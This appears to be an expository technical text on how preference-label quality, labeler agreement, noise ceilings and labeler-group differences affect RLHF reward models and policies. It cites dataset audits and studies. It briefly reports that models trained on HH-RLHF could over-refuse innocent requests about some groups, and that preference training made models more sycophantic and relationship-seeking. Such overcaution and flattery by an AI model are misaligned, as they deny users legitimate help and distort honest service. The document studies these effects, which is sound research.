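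More qualified labelers do not necessarily agree more. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. Three experts labeled each of the 5,651 pairs. Raw agreement was 71.4%, Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two labelers) was 0.428, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. The choice of pairs partly explains these modest figures. They discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each query, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. Pairing good reports with bad ones could have raised agreement.

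Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether each of 200 pairs was a properly controlled comparison. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0.000. One annotator must have given the same answer every time and the other a different answer once, so chance agreement was also 99.5%. Their answers provide no evidence that they would recognise the same faulty pairs, although neither annotator was careless. Preference labels rarely have this problem if the order of the responses is random, but it is common with labels such as "harmful" or "contains an error", which apply to few responses.

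An agreement coefficient also depends on whether developers compute it before or after cleaning the data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons. They collected three to five labels for each comparison on a six-step scale, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two steps. The weighting also treats a disagreement between "better" and "much better" as minor. The filtering is a sensible way to clean data, but the 0.890 measures agreement only among the labels that remained and is not comparable with the 0.428 that Lv and colleagues found.

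Some of the disagreement between labelers comes from each labeler's own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They kept 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better", but only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that even labelers with identical tastes would often disagree on close pairs.

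### The noise ceiling

If the labels contain mistakes, a perfect reward model will disagree with some of them. The noise ceiling is the highest ranking accuracy that any model could reach on such labels. To estimate it, suppose that every pair has a true label and that each labeler independently matches it with probability p. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

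InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives a probability p of about 0.84 that a single label is correct. A reward model that always chose the true label would therefore match only about 84% of single labels.

An imperfect model's measured accuracy m is similarly lower than the probability q that it matches the true label. If the model's errors are independent of the labelers',

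m = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If p is 0.84, a measured accuracy of 70% gives a q of about 0.80. The model is then wrong on about 20% of the pairs rather than 30%, and each additional point of measured accuracy corresponds to about 1.5 points of real improvement.

Lv and colleagues instead treat their experts' raw agreement of 71.4% as a practical upper bound. Their best model, which writes scoring criteria for each query, reached 65.68% on held-out pairs, and they conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. However, they tested the model against the majority of three labels, which is more reliable than a single label. On the assumptions above, p is 0.83 and the majority is right 92% of the time, so a perfect model would score 92%. A score of 65.68% would mean that their model matched the true label on only about 69% of the pairs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a model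 that exceeded raw agreement in practice. People judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with one another 56.0% of the time, but a language model matched their majority choice 72.0% of the time.

The weakest assumption here is that p is the same for every pair. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers ranged from as low as 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to as high as 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. At the opposite extreme, labelers would be certain about some pairs and guess at random on the rest. Agreement of 72.6% would then mean certainty on 45.2% of the pairs and guessing on the other 54.8%. The best possible score would be 45.2% plus half of 54.8%, or 72.6%, the same as raw agreement. If labelers err independently, the ceiling for InstructGPT lies between these extremes, at 73% to 84%. The corresponding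 range for Lv and colleagues' majority labels is 71% to 92%, and their interpretation is correct only if the ceiling is at the bottom of that range.

Collecting several labels per pair helps narrow the range. If labelers guess at random on the difficult pairs, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single label. If p is the same for every pair, voting removes many of the errors. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels on part of their data, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If p were constant and researchers and labelers were equally accurate, agreement would have risen to 78%. The small difference suggests that their ceiling was closer to the upper end of the range, although they give no margin of error for the increase.

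The independence of labelers' errors is harder to verify. Labelers who make the same mistakes agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict, so the estimate of their accuracy, p, is too high. In other cases, there may be no single true label because different groups of people want different answers.

### Shared mistakes and validity

In a hypothetical dataset, the better response sounds hesitant in 20% of the pairs, and every labeler chooses the confident one instead. In the other 80%, each labeler independently chooses the better response 90% of the time. Two labelers agree on 86% of all pairs, which gives an estimated label accuracy of 92% under the formula, but the actual accuracy is only 72%. Collecting more labels per pair would not expose the problem. Discarding the pairs on which two labelers disagree would raise the biased share from 20% to 23%, because all the discarded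 pairs would come from the unbiased part.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found evidence of this kind of bias: people were less likely to notice factual errors when a response sounded confident. The researchers gave several language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and separate groups of crowdworkers rated the responses for quality, assertiveness and errors. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses.

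Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were correlated at 0.68 across the responses. Hosking and colleagues cannot tell whether assertiveness made responses seem better or better responses seemed more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' labels is stronger evidence of a bias, although the researchers knew their own hypothesis and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

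An earlier part of the same work tested which errors affect a general quality rating. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 responses, and another rated the same responses from 1 to 5. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing to answer had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller weights. People can see a refusal at a glance but have to work to find a false statement. The crowdworkers also agreed more about refusals than about factual errors, with chance-corrected scores of 0.94 and 0.64. Hosking and colleagues describe even 0.64 as good agreement, so an agreement check would not have revealed that the crowdworkers were missing factual errors.

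Labelers can also interpret the question in a way the developers did not intend. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeat tests cannot detect this problem, because a labeler who always uses the same meaning will answer consistently. Developers have to interview labelers or analyse how different groups respond to the same items.

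Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency is not always random. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, 16.7% of paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Averaging more ratings from the same mixture of people would not remove this difference. Part of it may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

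Discussing comparisons can raise agreement between labellers, but higher agreement doesn't show that the labels are valid. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with one another. They may have pointed out errors the others had missed or persuaded one another of the same mistaken view, and either could produce the same agreement rate.

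### Audits of preference datasets

An audit checks the responses in labelled pairs against an explicit standard. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset with separate "helpful" and "harmless" parts. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and then marked the more harmful of two responses, without a definition of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the conversations that the crowdworkers had judged less harmful. The model refused for a safety reason or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, it was harmless because it had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

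These labels may all correctly answer the question the crowdworkers received. A reward model could still learn from them that a bad answer is better than a worse one, but such pairs provide little information about how much better a proper refusal would be. Using the preferred responses as demonstrations, as Chehbouni and colleagues did before DPO in their training experiments, is more dangerous because many of those responses are nonsense or harmful.

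For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), annotators checked 50 of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and judged more than 40% of them incorrect. The margin of error for a sample this small is about 14 percentage points, and an incorrect answer can still be better than the rejected one. It is more serious if labelers prefer a false answer to a true one, and detecting this requires an independent source for the truth.

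Developers can also measure which traits the labels reward. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three datasets on a scale where positive values mean that labelers favour a trait. Politeness scored 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM, but only 0.01 in votes from a public chatbot arena. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in MultiPref and 0.01 in PRISM. The arena votes also showed almost no preference for less harmful responses, so developers who want to train a model for safety may need more than a general preference dataset.

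Some differences between labels may come from the labelling process. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels for general, scientific and coding tasks cluster around "better", whereas those for multilingual tasks cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may have trained their annotators differently, although easier multilingual prompts could also explain the result. They also checked for position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first. Negative labels favour the first response and positive labels the second, and the average was close to zero, so any such bias was small.

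### Coverage of the policy's prompts and responses

The pairs that train a reward model should include the kinds of response it will later score. Stiennon and colleagues published unusually detailed counts of their pairs by source. About 54% of the roughly 65,000 pairs behind their final reward model compared only summaries from humans or the two earliest supervised models. About 23% included at least one summary from a policy trained with PPO, up from about 6% for the previous reward model. The team chose the sources as it went along and acknowledges having no systematic plan.

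Pairs from older or weaker models contain too many crude mistakes and too few subtle ones. If the worse response is usually off-topic or incoherent, a reward model can reach high accuracy by detecting those faults, with little training on pairs of fluent answers where one contains a false claim. A newer policy may also develop habits that labelers never saw in earlier models and so never marked down. A cue that helps predict preferences between one model's outputs can also stop working on another's. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback.

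Better coverage tends to reduce agreement. In Stiennon et al., researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% when comparing two summaries from the same PPO policy. A team that judged its dataset by agreement alone would therefore favour the older, easier pairs. If every label on a given kind of pair is equally likely to be right, 65% agreement means that a single label is right about 77% of the time and a majority of three about 87%. Three labels on a hard pair are roughly as reliable as one label on an easy pair, which is right about 89% of the time. Pairs from the current policy therefore cost more to label well, but they are also the most useful for training the reward model.

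If researchers keep collecting new pairs as the policy improves, labelers may also gradually change their standards. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the supervised baseline and human-written summaries in most batches. The rate at which labelers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant, so they found no sign of drift.

Wang and colleagues criticise older datasets, including HH-RLHF, for their simple prompts and weak models. The prompts in their own dataset come from real conversations with chatbots and cover 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. The responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, the smallest with about 2 billion parameters. A team using the dataset for a 2026 policy would have a similar problem, since many of the responses would be much weaker than the policy's own.

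Prompts need the same check as responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares users' claims in three preference datasets. Factual claims dominate in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment has relatively more about morals, relationships and how users see themselves. A reward model trained only on HH-RLHF would have had fewer examples of situations such as a user seeking reassurance about a quarrel. The wording of prompts also matters. Chehbouni and colleagues found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of HH-RLHF than in the helpful part, and that training on the dataset could make models refuse innocent requests about some groups more than others.

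### Predicting reward model quality from the dataset

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested whether simple measurements of a dataset can predict how good a reward model it will produce. They trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS and SafeRLHF. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a public benchmark with sections on chat, reasoning and safety.

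Larger training sets improved accuracy on pairs from the same dataset, most clearly for SafeRLHF, but often did not improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. How well the data matched the task therefore mattered more than the number of pairs. The experiment cannot show which property made the better data better, because it used only four datasets and they differ in many ways at once.

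Information content was measured by the similarity between the two responses in a pair, and models were expected to learn more from dissimilar responses. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, but this result suggests that such pairs do not by themselves seriously harm a larger reward model.

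To test robustness to noise, Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels. The resulting models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and they conclude that all four datasets are highly robust to noise. That conclusion is too strong for the lowest result, which came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

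The robustness has a simple explanation. If labelers prefer A with probability P and someone reverses a random fraction f of the labels, the new probability is

P′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(P − 0.5)

With f at 0.3, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.66. A is still more likely to be preferred, so a model that learns the new probabilities ranks the pair correctly, but the difference between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues observed predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5 in this way as they added noise. The smaller difference does not affect ranking accuracy, but it could matter in PPO, which balances differences in reward against the KL penalty.

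Random noise also increases the amount of data a reward model needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noise-free versions. The results still followed the scaling trend predicted by the theory, but slightly less closely, possibly because the noise needs more comparisons to average out. In the simulations of *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), noisier labels produced larger and more variable losses relative to the best achievable result. None of these experiments tested systematic errors. Random reversals cancel out with enough data, but annotators' shared preference for confident answers would not, so a much smaller bias could badly damage a dataset that remains usable with 30% random noise.

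Since random noise averages out, discarding uncertain labels can waste information. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still improved the reward model, and that excluding labelers with poor agreement did not help. They did filter the validation set they used to choose between reward models, keeping only labels confident enough for an expected 80% agreement with the researchers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise tests models only on pairs where one response was "much better". Such filtering raises a test set's noise ceiling but also makes the test easier, so accuracy on it will overstate how well a model handles close pairs.

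## Results by labeler group

Random label noise averages out as a dataset grows, but a consistent difference between groups of labelers does not. Suppose group A gives 80% of the labels and group B gives 20%. Members of each group agree with one another, but the two groups prefer different responses on a quarter of the pairs. A reward model that always predicts A's preference scores 100% on A's labels, 75% on B's and 95% overall. If the contested pairs are the ones about religion, the model gets every one of B's religious preferences wrong.

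Agreement checks would not reveal this. Two labelers drawn at random come from different groups 32% of the time, so they agree on 92% of the pairs. At that agreement rate, the noise ceiling formula gives a best possible score of about 96%, and a developer whose reward model reached 95% would conclude that it had almost no room to improve. Taking the majority of three labels per pair makes the problem worse, because B's choice then becomes the label on only about 10% of the contested pairs instead of 20%.

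### Held-out labelers in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* tests whether a reward model can predict the choices of labelers whose data it was not trained on. The team split its labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was held out once. Accuracy was 72.4% (±0.4 points) for labelers in the training set and 69.6% (±0.9) for the held-out group. In a separate check on the policies, labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers.

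The drop of 2.8 points is small, so the reward model had mostly learned preferences that these labelers shared. However, the held-out labelers in both tests came from the same vendors as the training labelers, whom the team describes as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The results are good evidence that the models transfer to new people hired in the same way, but they provide very little evidence about other populations.

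A split like this also can't detect a group that the model neglects in every part. If each of the five parts contained 80% A and 20% B, a reward model that always followed A would score 95% on both the training labelers and the held-out ones. A test of transfer to another population has to hold out everyone from one country, age group or political party. InstructGPT had about 40 labelers, too few for many such tests, and most of its comparisons had only one label, so the researchers could seldom see where labelers disagreed.

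### What one reward model learns from mixed preferences

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) shows that a single reward model trained on pooled labels learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many labels each group gives. On the contested pairs in the example above, that average is an 80% probability that a labeler prefers group A's choice. This prediction is perfectly calibrated for the pool, but group A always makes that choice and group B never does. PPO then trains the policy towards group A's choice because the reward model scores it higher.

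The study used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labelers with conflicting preferences, and trained a single reward model on datasets that mixed their preferences in different proportions. Its overall accuracy figure weights the groups equally. The last column below weights them by their share of the training data, as a typical held-out test set would.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
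|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy on the minority group falls by 28 points between the first row and the last, to worse than guessing, while the weighted accuracy hardly changes. The size of the fall may differ in human data, because simulated labelers probably have more uniform preferences than real people. But a pooled test set would hide the fall whatever its size.

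*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the labeler's identity and instructions as examples of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

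The Borda winner may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Response b beats a 40% of the time and c every time, so its average is 70%, and the reward model scores it highest. Without c in the comparisons, a would score highest. The reward model's ranking of two responses therefore depends partly on which other responses the developers chose to show the labelers.

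It also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer c to b, the average for b would drop to 40% and their favourite would come first.

Labels record which response a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If leaving the grant out is worth 1 unit to each of the 80% who are well off, and including it is worth 10 units to each of the rest, then including it is worth more on average, at 2 units per user against 0.8. But 80% of the labels would favour leaving it out, so the reward model would score that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. The labels would be identical if the information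 were worth only 0.1 units to each low-income student. No method that uses only the comparisons can tell these cases apart, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result in general. They also caution that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous if a few people hold extreme ones.

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real datasets compare only a few responses to each prompt, and a neural network generalises between prompts, so the theorem describes a tendency and does not predict exact scores. The reward model does rank responses by their average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. Differences between groups rarely meet this condition, because they depend on what the response is about.

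### Datasets and audits with labeler attributes

Testing for differences between labeler groups requires a record of who gave each label. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and gave 68,371 ratings across 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The United Kingdom and United States samples, of 300 people each, match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole skews towards White, Western and English-speaking people. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two groups may give different ratings because they asked about different things.

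*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. It makes it easier to separate differences between people from differences between prompts, because at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 shared prompts. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) evaluated finished models with a much larger sample of 23,404 people in the UK and the US, who judged 28 models. The sample covered 22 strata defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, which gives better estimates for small groups in those two countries but none for other countries.

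Researchers can also audit a finished reward model by checking whose opinions its scores resemble. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with each possible answer as a response. Elle converted the scores into a probability distribution and measured its distance from the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's opinions overall depended mainly on which model was tested. On PRISM, the models scored between 0.732 and 0.930 on a similar measure, where 1 is a perfect match. Ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them gave more consistent results, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that prompting the models to take a particular group's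 view corrected their biases.

These correlations varied widely by attribute, from 0.91 for income to 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship, so the models shared an ordering on only some of them. Three of the seven models came from one project, OpenAssistant, which may account for some of the similarity.

Turning rewards into opinions also creates a problem. If a model gives four answers nearly equal scores, the conversion gives each a probability of about 25%, and the model will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. This could partly explain why people with more extreme political views ranked low. Measuring how often the model's rankings match each group's labels would avoid this problem and test the model on the kind of response it scores in training.

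### Remedies and their costs

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which outputs a range of possible scores for each response in place of a single number. In one version the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s indicates that people, or the instructions they followed, disagree about the response. This requires no information about the labelers, but for the same reason it cannot identify who disagrees.

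In tests on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, the responses themselves accounted for a 0.89 share of the variation in scores from a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method therefore detected that the combined labels followed different criteria, without being told which criterion each label followed. A second version of the model gave lower values in all three cases (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so a developer needs a comparison dataset to interpret the number.

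The same information can make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their score range preferred it 13.4% of the time, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. A policy trained on such scores would tend to avoid any response that people disagree about. This helps prevent harmful answers, but it can also remove information that only a minority needs, such as information about the Pell Grant.

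A developer who wants to protect particular groups can train a reward model for each. Chakraborty and colleagues do this without asking for anyone's demographic details. Their algorithm assigns each labeler to whichever reward model best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned labelers, and repeats. The policy then maximises the reward of the worst-off group:

max_π min_u E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β KL(π, π_SFT)

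where r_u is the reward model for group u. At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and runs a PPO update on that group's reward model. *MPO* (2025) relates this to training on a weighted sum of several rewards: the worst-group objective uses whichever weights are least favourable to the current policy.

For one pair of simulated groups, the policy trained in this way beat the starting model 57.5% of the time according to the first group's preferences and 60.0% according to the second's. With a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mixture, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. But Chakraborty and colleagues built their group reward models from evenly balanced data, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an even mixture, which gave 56.0% and 52.0%. On two other pairs of groups, the advantage over the even mixture was about one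 to three points, and the test used only 50 prompts. Much of the minority's improvement may therefore come from balancing the data, which is far simpler than changing the objective.

The worst-group objective also compares scores from different reward models, but the labels do not fix the zero point of each model's scores. An arbitrary constant can therefore determine which group appears to be worst off. Setting each model's average score on the same demonstrations to zero would give the scores a common zero point, but not a common unit of benefit. A group with few labels will also have an unreliable reward model, and the objective may direct most of the training towards that group.

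Models can also be personalised by learning from each person's own preferences. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries returned. Each talked to four models based on Llama without knowing which was which. These were the ordinary model, one with a description of the participant in its prompt, one trained with DPO on everyone's pooled preferences, and one trained with DPO using a small set of learned numbers to represent the individual. Participants preferred both DPO-trained models to the other two, but individual training was only marginally better than pooled training, so a diverse pool of labels gave these participants most of the benefit of personalisation.

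The individual model required a persistent identifier for each user and about 46 ratings per person, the average in PRISM. Users without ratings received a generic version. Participants were more comfortable with being asked for their preferences than with having them inferred from demographics or past chats. Both kinds of preference training also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, so a high rating from a user is not enough to show that personalisation is good for them.

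Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the right order but predicted an individual's choices much less accurately than that person's own earlier choices did. Results from simulated groups, including those for the worst-group objective, therefore need to be confirmed with real groups.

### Personalized RewardBench

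*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what an individual wants. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with about five points that the user wanted the answer to address. A language model wrote one response that covered those points and one that deliberately avoided them, and human annotators rated how well each response met them on a scale of 1 to 5. Depending on the subject, the average rating was 4.84 to 4.93 for responses that covered the points and 1.44 to 1.49 for those that avoided them.

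Ma and colleagues conclude that the two responses differ only in how well they suit the user, but their ratings also show a smaller difference in general quality. On the society questions, preferred responses averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and rejected ones 4.30. A simple classifier given only stylistic features, such as function words or sentence length, identified the preferred response 61% to 65% of the time.

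The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached between 72.4% and 75.9% accuracy in the three subjects. By default, the reward models received no information about the user, so these scores mainly measure how often a user's wishes match what people generally like. When Gemini received the user's actual list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. In practice, the difficulty is working out these points from the user's history. Adding the history to the prompt lowered accuracy, but a separate model trained to turn the history into a list of likely points recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above the default.

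Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts which reward models produce better policies. They used six reward models to select the best of 16 responses and to train a small policy with PPO, and another language model judged the results against each user's points. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgements was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, higher than for two older personalised benchmarks. But with only six reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the second-best policy under both methods. Their narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy account for the limited number of questions, but not for the small number of reward models. The benchmark can show that a reward model misses individual preferences, but it is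 not yet a reliable way to choose one for training.

### Tests at each stage

Developers can compare results by labeler group only if they collect the necessary records from the start. A pseudonymous identifier for each labeler is enough to measure differences between individuals. Comparing labelers by country, age or political views also requires recording those attributes, which are sensitive and can identify someone in a small team.

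| Stage | Test by group |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Each group's share of the writers, and its ratings of a common sample |
| Preference data | Each group's share of the labels, and agreement within and between groups on the same pairs |
| Reward model | Ranking accuracy and calibration on held-out labels from each group |
| Policy | Win rate among judges from each group, on the same prompts and responses, with an interval |

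Agreement within a labeler group helps to interpret the reward model's accuracy on that group. If the model scores 65% on group B and 73% on group A, it may not have learned B's preferences as well, or B's labels may be less consistent. Inconsistency is an unlikely explanation if B's members agree with one another as often as A's do. Developers can also train a second model with more of B's labels. If accuracy on B rises, the first model had not learned all it could about B's preferences.

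A pooled win rate can hide the fact that a new policy is worse for one group. If labelers in group A prefer the new policy 60% of the time and those in group B only 40%, an 80:20 mix of A and B gives a win rate of 56%, and the developers would probably release the policy.

Small groups limit what any of these tests can establish. For an accuracy or win rate p measured on n independent labels, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n). When p is 75%, the margin is 12 points with 50 labels and 2.7 points with 1,000. Developers need about 1,250 labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 75% in one group and 70% in another.

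Evaluators need still more labels if each labeler contributes many, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other. If 20 people give 50 labels each, and the correlation between results for the same person is 0.05, the 1,000 labels provide only as much information as about 290 independent ones. The margin of error for a result of 75% then grows from 2.7 percentage points to 5. In PRISM's UK sample, a group that makes up 5% of the British population might have nearly 700 ratings, but they would reflect the tastes of only about 15 people.

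When a group's confidence interval is wide and includes 50%, the group may still be dissatisfied with the new policy. For example, if members of a small group prefer the new policy in 57% of 65 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 69%, so the group may well prefer the old policy. Testing many groups creates the opposite risk of finding differences that aren't real. Among 60 groups with no real differences, about three will show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. Developers can limit this risk by choosing the most important groups in advance and repeating any surprising result with new labelers.

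### Disagreements that call for a rule

When labeler groups disagree about tone or detail, a model can give each person what they prefer. But some disagreements affect people outside the conversation. If groups disagree about whether a model should help someone harass a neighbour, fitting each group's preferences would make the neighbour's safety depend on who was asking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's alternative of looking for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, even though their moral beliefs differ. Developers would state these principles, instruct every labeler to apply them, and test whether the policy follows them.

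In the HH-RLHF experiment, a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer on 3.7% of the trick prompts but was no better than guessing at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both sets of labels was far better at judging helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the prompts, because it had no rule for which criterion should take priority. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers who know which criterion each label followed can train separate reward models and combine them explicitly. They could then give harmlessness priority when a request is dangerous.

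Someone still has to write the rule, and people may disagree about it as much as they did about the responses. The InstructGPT team wrote the instructions for its labelers, but does not claim that its researchers, labelers or customers are the right source of preferences. It suggests giving more weight to members of a minority when a text disproportionately affects them, which is itself a rule about whose preferences count. Results by group are still useful once there is a rule. If two groups apply the same instruction differently, its wording may be ambiguous. If both apply it consistently but one group finds the resulting policy much worse, developers have a reason to reconsider the rule.

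## Reward model ranking accuracy and the policies it produces

Suppose labelers from every group agree that four responses to a prompt rank A, B, C, D from best to worst. One reward model ranks them D, A, B, C, so it gets the three pairs among A, B and C right and the three pairs involving D wrong. A second ranks them A, D, C, B, so it gets the three pairs involving A right and the other three wrong. Both models have a ranking accuracy of 50%, but best-of-four sampling over these responses returns D, the worst, with the first model and A, the best, with the second.

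Ranking accuracy gives every pair the same weight, but an optimiser relies on some pairs far more than others. Best-of-n sampling depends only on which response scores highest. PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure, and on the scores of responses that may be very different from those in the test pairs. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to train policies with many reward models and compare the policies' performance with the reward models' accuracy.

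### Accuracy as a predictor of policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran such an experiment with ten reward models. They needed a gold reward they could compute for any response, which human preferences cannot provide, so they used reward models as the gold reward too. They trained all ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but randomly reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy was the share of pairs on which it agreed with the gold reward in RewardBench, the public benchmark Shen and colleagues also used. For each reward model, they optimised the same Llama model by best-of-n sampling and, separately, by PPO without a KL penalty.

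To measure how well a proxy worked, they used what they call the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

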